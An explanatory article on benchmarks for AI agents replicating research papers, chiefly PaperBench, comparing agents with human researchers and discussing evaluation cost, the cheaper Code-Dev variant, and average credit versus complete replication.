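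LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a higher score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is the only entry on the site's PaperBench leaderboard. It doesn't specify the scaffold, the judge, the set of papers, or whether the score is for the full test or for PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version that grades code without running it. On the full test, 63.5% would be three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but on Code-Dev it would be a much smaller improvement over o1's 43.4%.

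OpenAI seems to have stopped reporting PaperBench scores for its leading models. In December 2025, it used PaperBench as one of four tests to judge whether a model had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the threshold. By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced most of those tests, and neither the GPT-6 Astra system card nor the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a PaperBench score.

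The system card does include another replication test, ReproBAIT, in which agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran the test on GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, a version of Astra trained to be helpful without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. These scores compare the rebuilt models' performance with that of the originals, whereas a PaperBench score is the share of rubric credit the agent earned.

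### Agents against researchers

To find out what a person would score, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They collected three attempts at each of four papers, matching each participant to the papers he or she felt most confident about. After a week, they let only the person with the best attempt at each paper continue. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours, including time when their experiments ran unattended.

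One of the four attempts ended after 24 hours, so the main comparison covers three papers. The best human attempts on those papers averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers, using IterativeAgent with an extended limit of 36 hours.

The o1 agent was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score barely rose after that. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and moved ahead after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 was good at writing code quickly but bad at working out how to improve it.

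Its results on all 20 papers fit this explanation. Extending the time limit from 12 to 36 hours raised o1's score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. The model scored slightly lower on the requirements for writing code and a few points higher on those for running the code and matching the paper's results.

The people had trouble finishing too.

| | Writing the code | Running it | Matching the results |
|---|---|---|---|
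| Best human attempts (3 papers, 48 hours) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |
| o1 (20 papers, 36 hours) | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

The two rows cover different sets of papers, so the gaps between them are approximate. But the top row shows that 41.4% is far from a finished replication. After 48 hours, more than a working week, the most successful people had written most of the code but matched less than a tenth of the results. An agent could beat their 41.4% and still be a long way from replicating the papers.

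With three papers, one unusually good or bad attempt could change the result considerably. The comparison also favoured the human participants in some ways. Starace and colleagues gave participants papers they felt confident about and let them use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The human score is also the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average.

The tables of individual runs show roughly how much that last difference matters. With a 12-hour limit, o1 averaged 24.4% over the 20 papers, but its best run on each paper averaged 29.8%. A similar gain of about 5 points would raise its score in the human comparison to roughly 32% and cut the people's lead from 15 points to 9 or 10. The people would probably still be ahead, but o1 dates from December 2024, so the result is little guide to how today's agents would do.

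### Researchers with and without ChatGPT

*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 288 researchers were randomly assigned to 103 teams to check social science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the "AI-led" teams gave ChatGPT as little guidance as possible. Each team tried to reproduce a paper's published results, find errors in its code and propose robustness checks.

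*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version and reports on the same experiment. The human-only teams reproduced the results in 94% of cases and the AI-assisted teams in 91%, a difference too small to show which did better. In the 2025 version, the AI-led teams were 57 percentage points behind the human-only teams, at about 37%.

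The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the results equally often, but the human-only teams found significantly more of the major errors. The AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led teams. According to the 2025 version, the AI-led teams were also 25 percentage points less likely than the others to propose thorough robustness checks and 33 points less likely to carry them out.

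A reproduction rate therefore can't be used to measure how well someone has checked a paper. The experiment measured the difference but didn't establish its cause. Researchers may have looked less closely at the code when ChatGPT was helping, or using ChatGPT may have taken time they would otherwise have spent looking for errors.

The 37% is out of date. The researchers had presented these findings by July 2025, and coding agents that can run programs on their own have improved greatly since. Claude Code scored 93% on SocSci-Repro-Bench, which includes only results that people had managed to reproduce. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, but the 93% suggests that a current agent would score much higher than 37%. Models have also become much better at finding planted errors. Only a new experiment could show whether researchers who work with these newer agents still find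 fewer errors than researchers who work alone.

### The cost of an attempt

Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt by o1 cost $400 in model use, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading added $66 per paper. Running one agent three times on the full benchmark, as they recommend, would therefore cost about $28,000, excluding the cost of the computers. That is a lot for a university group, but cheap compared with human work. A 48-hour attempt by a person would cost $4,800 at $100 an hour, the rate the researchers assume for expert graders.

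PaperBench includes a variant called Code-Dev to reduce the cost of evaluation. It needs no GPU, attempts should take half as long, and grading costs $10 per paper. A full run would cost about $4,200 instead of $9,300. PaperBench suggests that even shorter attempts might be enough, since o1 barely improved after the first hour.

The saving is worthwhile only if the cheap test predicts the expensive one. Starace and colleagues call the relationship weak. Using o1's results, they found a correlation of 0.48, which means that its Code-Dev scores accounted for only about 23% of the variation in its full scores. The line of best fit was

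full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points

For o1's average of 43.4%, the line gives 24.5%, almost exactly o1's score on the full test. The prediction is often far off for individual attempts, because good code doesn't always run.

Code-Dev may still have been a good way to rank agents in 2025. Starace and colleagues report separate scores on the three kinds of requirement for ten combinations of model, scaffold and time limit. Across those ten, the correlation between the score for writing code and the overall score is about 0.99. It is that high partly because the overall score includes the code requirements, and partly because these agents earned almost nothing for running their code or matching results, so little else distinguished them.

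PaperBench Code-Dev was most reliable for agents that were bad at everything except writing code, and it won't be as reliable for better agents. If two agents both write nearly perfect code, but only one notices that its training run has failed and fixes it, Code-Dev will give them the same score.

### Average credit and complete success

Most of these scores are averages of partial credit. A benchmark can also report the share of papers that an agent replicates completely, which can rank agents differently. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten papers.

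| | Average score | Papers completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A scores 60% on every paper | 60% | 0 |
| Agent B scores 100% on four papers and 10% on six | 46% | 4 |

Agent A is better on average, but anyone who needs replicated papers should use Agent B.

*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark about conflicts between AI agents that use computers, shows something similar in real results. Kimi K3 completed 21.8% of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Luna's 19.8%, but its average score was lower, at 55.9% to Luna's 60.4%. The difference in completed tasks could easily be chance, while the difference in averages probably isn't. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 66.8% but completed only 28.7% of the tasks.

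The two measures can also give opposite impressions of an agent's progress. Suppose a paper has 100 requirements and an agent has the same independent chance *p* of meeting each one. Its average score is *p*, and its chance of meeting them all is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Average score | Chance of a complete replication |
|---|---|
| 20% | Practically zero |
| 80% | Practically zero |
| 97% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 61% |

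Between the first two rows, the agent improves greatly but still completes no replications. Between the last two, its average score rises by only 2.5 points, yet it goes from almost always failing to usually completing the replication. Real requirements tend to pass or fail together, so complete replications would become common earlier than the table shows. The completion rate would still stay near zero while the agent improved, then jump with little warning.

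The PaperBench results from April 2025 fall in the early part of this curve. No listed run scored above 68%, so no agent had completed a paper by any reasonable definition. IterativeAgent nearly doubled o1's average score, but o1 still completed no papers. On PaperBenchX in October 2026, the best agent averaged 59% but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks.

A completion rate also depends on what counts as complete. All twelve agent runs in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* finished successfully. In that workflow, a run is complete when every target on its recorded list has passed the required checks. An important result missing from the list doesn't lower the completion rate, so the paper also measures how many of the right targets each run covered. PaperBench's experts wrote hundreds of requirements for some papers and didn't expect even the original authors'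 code to meet them all. The gap between twelve complete runs in the first test and none in PaperBench may reflect the difference in standards as much as any difference between the agents.

### From replication to original research

A replication score is only indirect evidence of research ability. *NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to match the best published results in papers from the *Nature* journals, classifies PaperBench, CORE-Bench and similar benchmarks as tests of work on known findings.

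OpenAI's results from December 2025 offer some evidence on whether replication skill carries over to other research work. Besides PaperBench, OpenAI tested its models on 20 problems from its own research, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. When GPT-5.2 came out, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the best model on both tests, but it solved only 8% of the research problems, or roughly one or two of the 20. The score was low partly because some of the problems were unsolvable under the test's conditions, as OpenAI later found.

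GPT-5.2-Codex then beat it on PaperBench, did no better on the research problems and did worse on a set of data-science competitions. With so few tasks, the differences may be noise, but the results suggest that a higher replication score does not reliably mean a better researcher.

Newer models have improved at both kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on OpenAI's current test of debugging the company's own research experiments, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both that test and ReproBAIT. OpenAI says the debugging score is still below its indicative threshold for High capability.

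Replicating or debugging someone else's experiment doesn't involve choosing what to study. To test that choice, each model could design experiments and draw conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. A model then couldn't score well just by being a good programmer.

A proper test of whether replication predicts research ability would give models of about the same age both replication tasks and open-ended research tasks, with the same scaffold and many attempts. Age matters because newer models are better at nearly everything, so replication and research scores would correlate across several years of models even if the two skills were unrelated. If the better replicators within a single generation were also the better researchers, that would be good evidence that replication tasks, which are cheaper and easier to grade, can substitute for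 open-ended ones.
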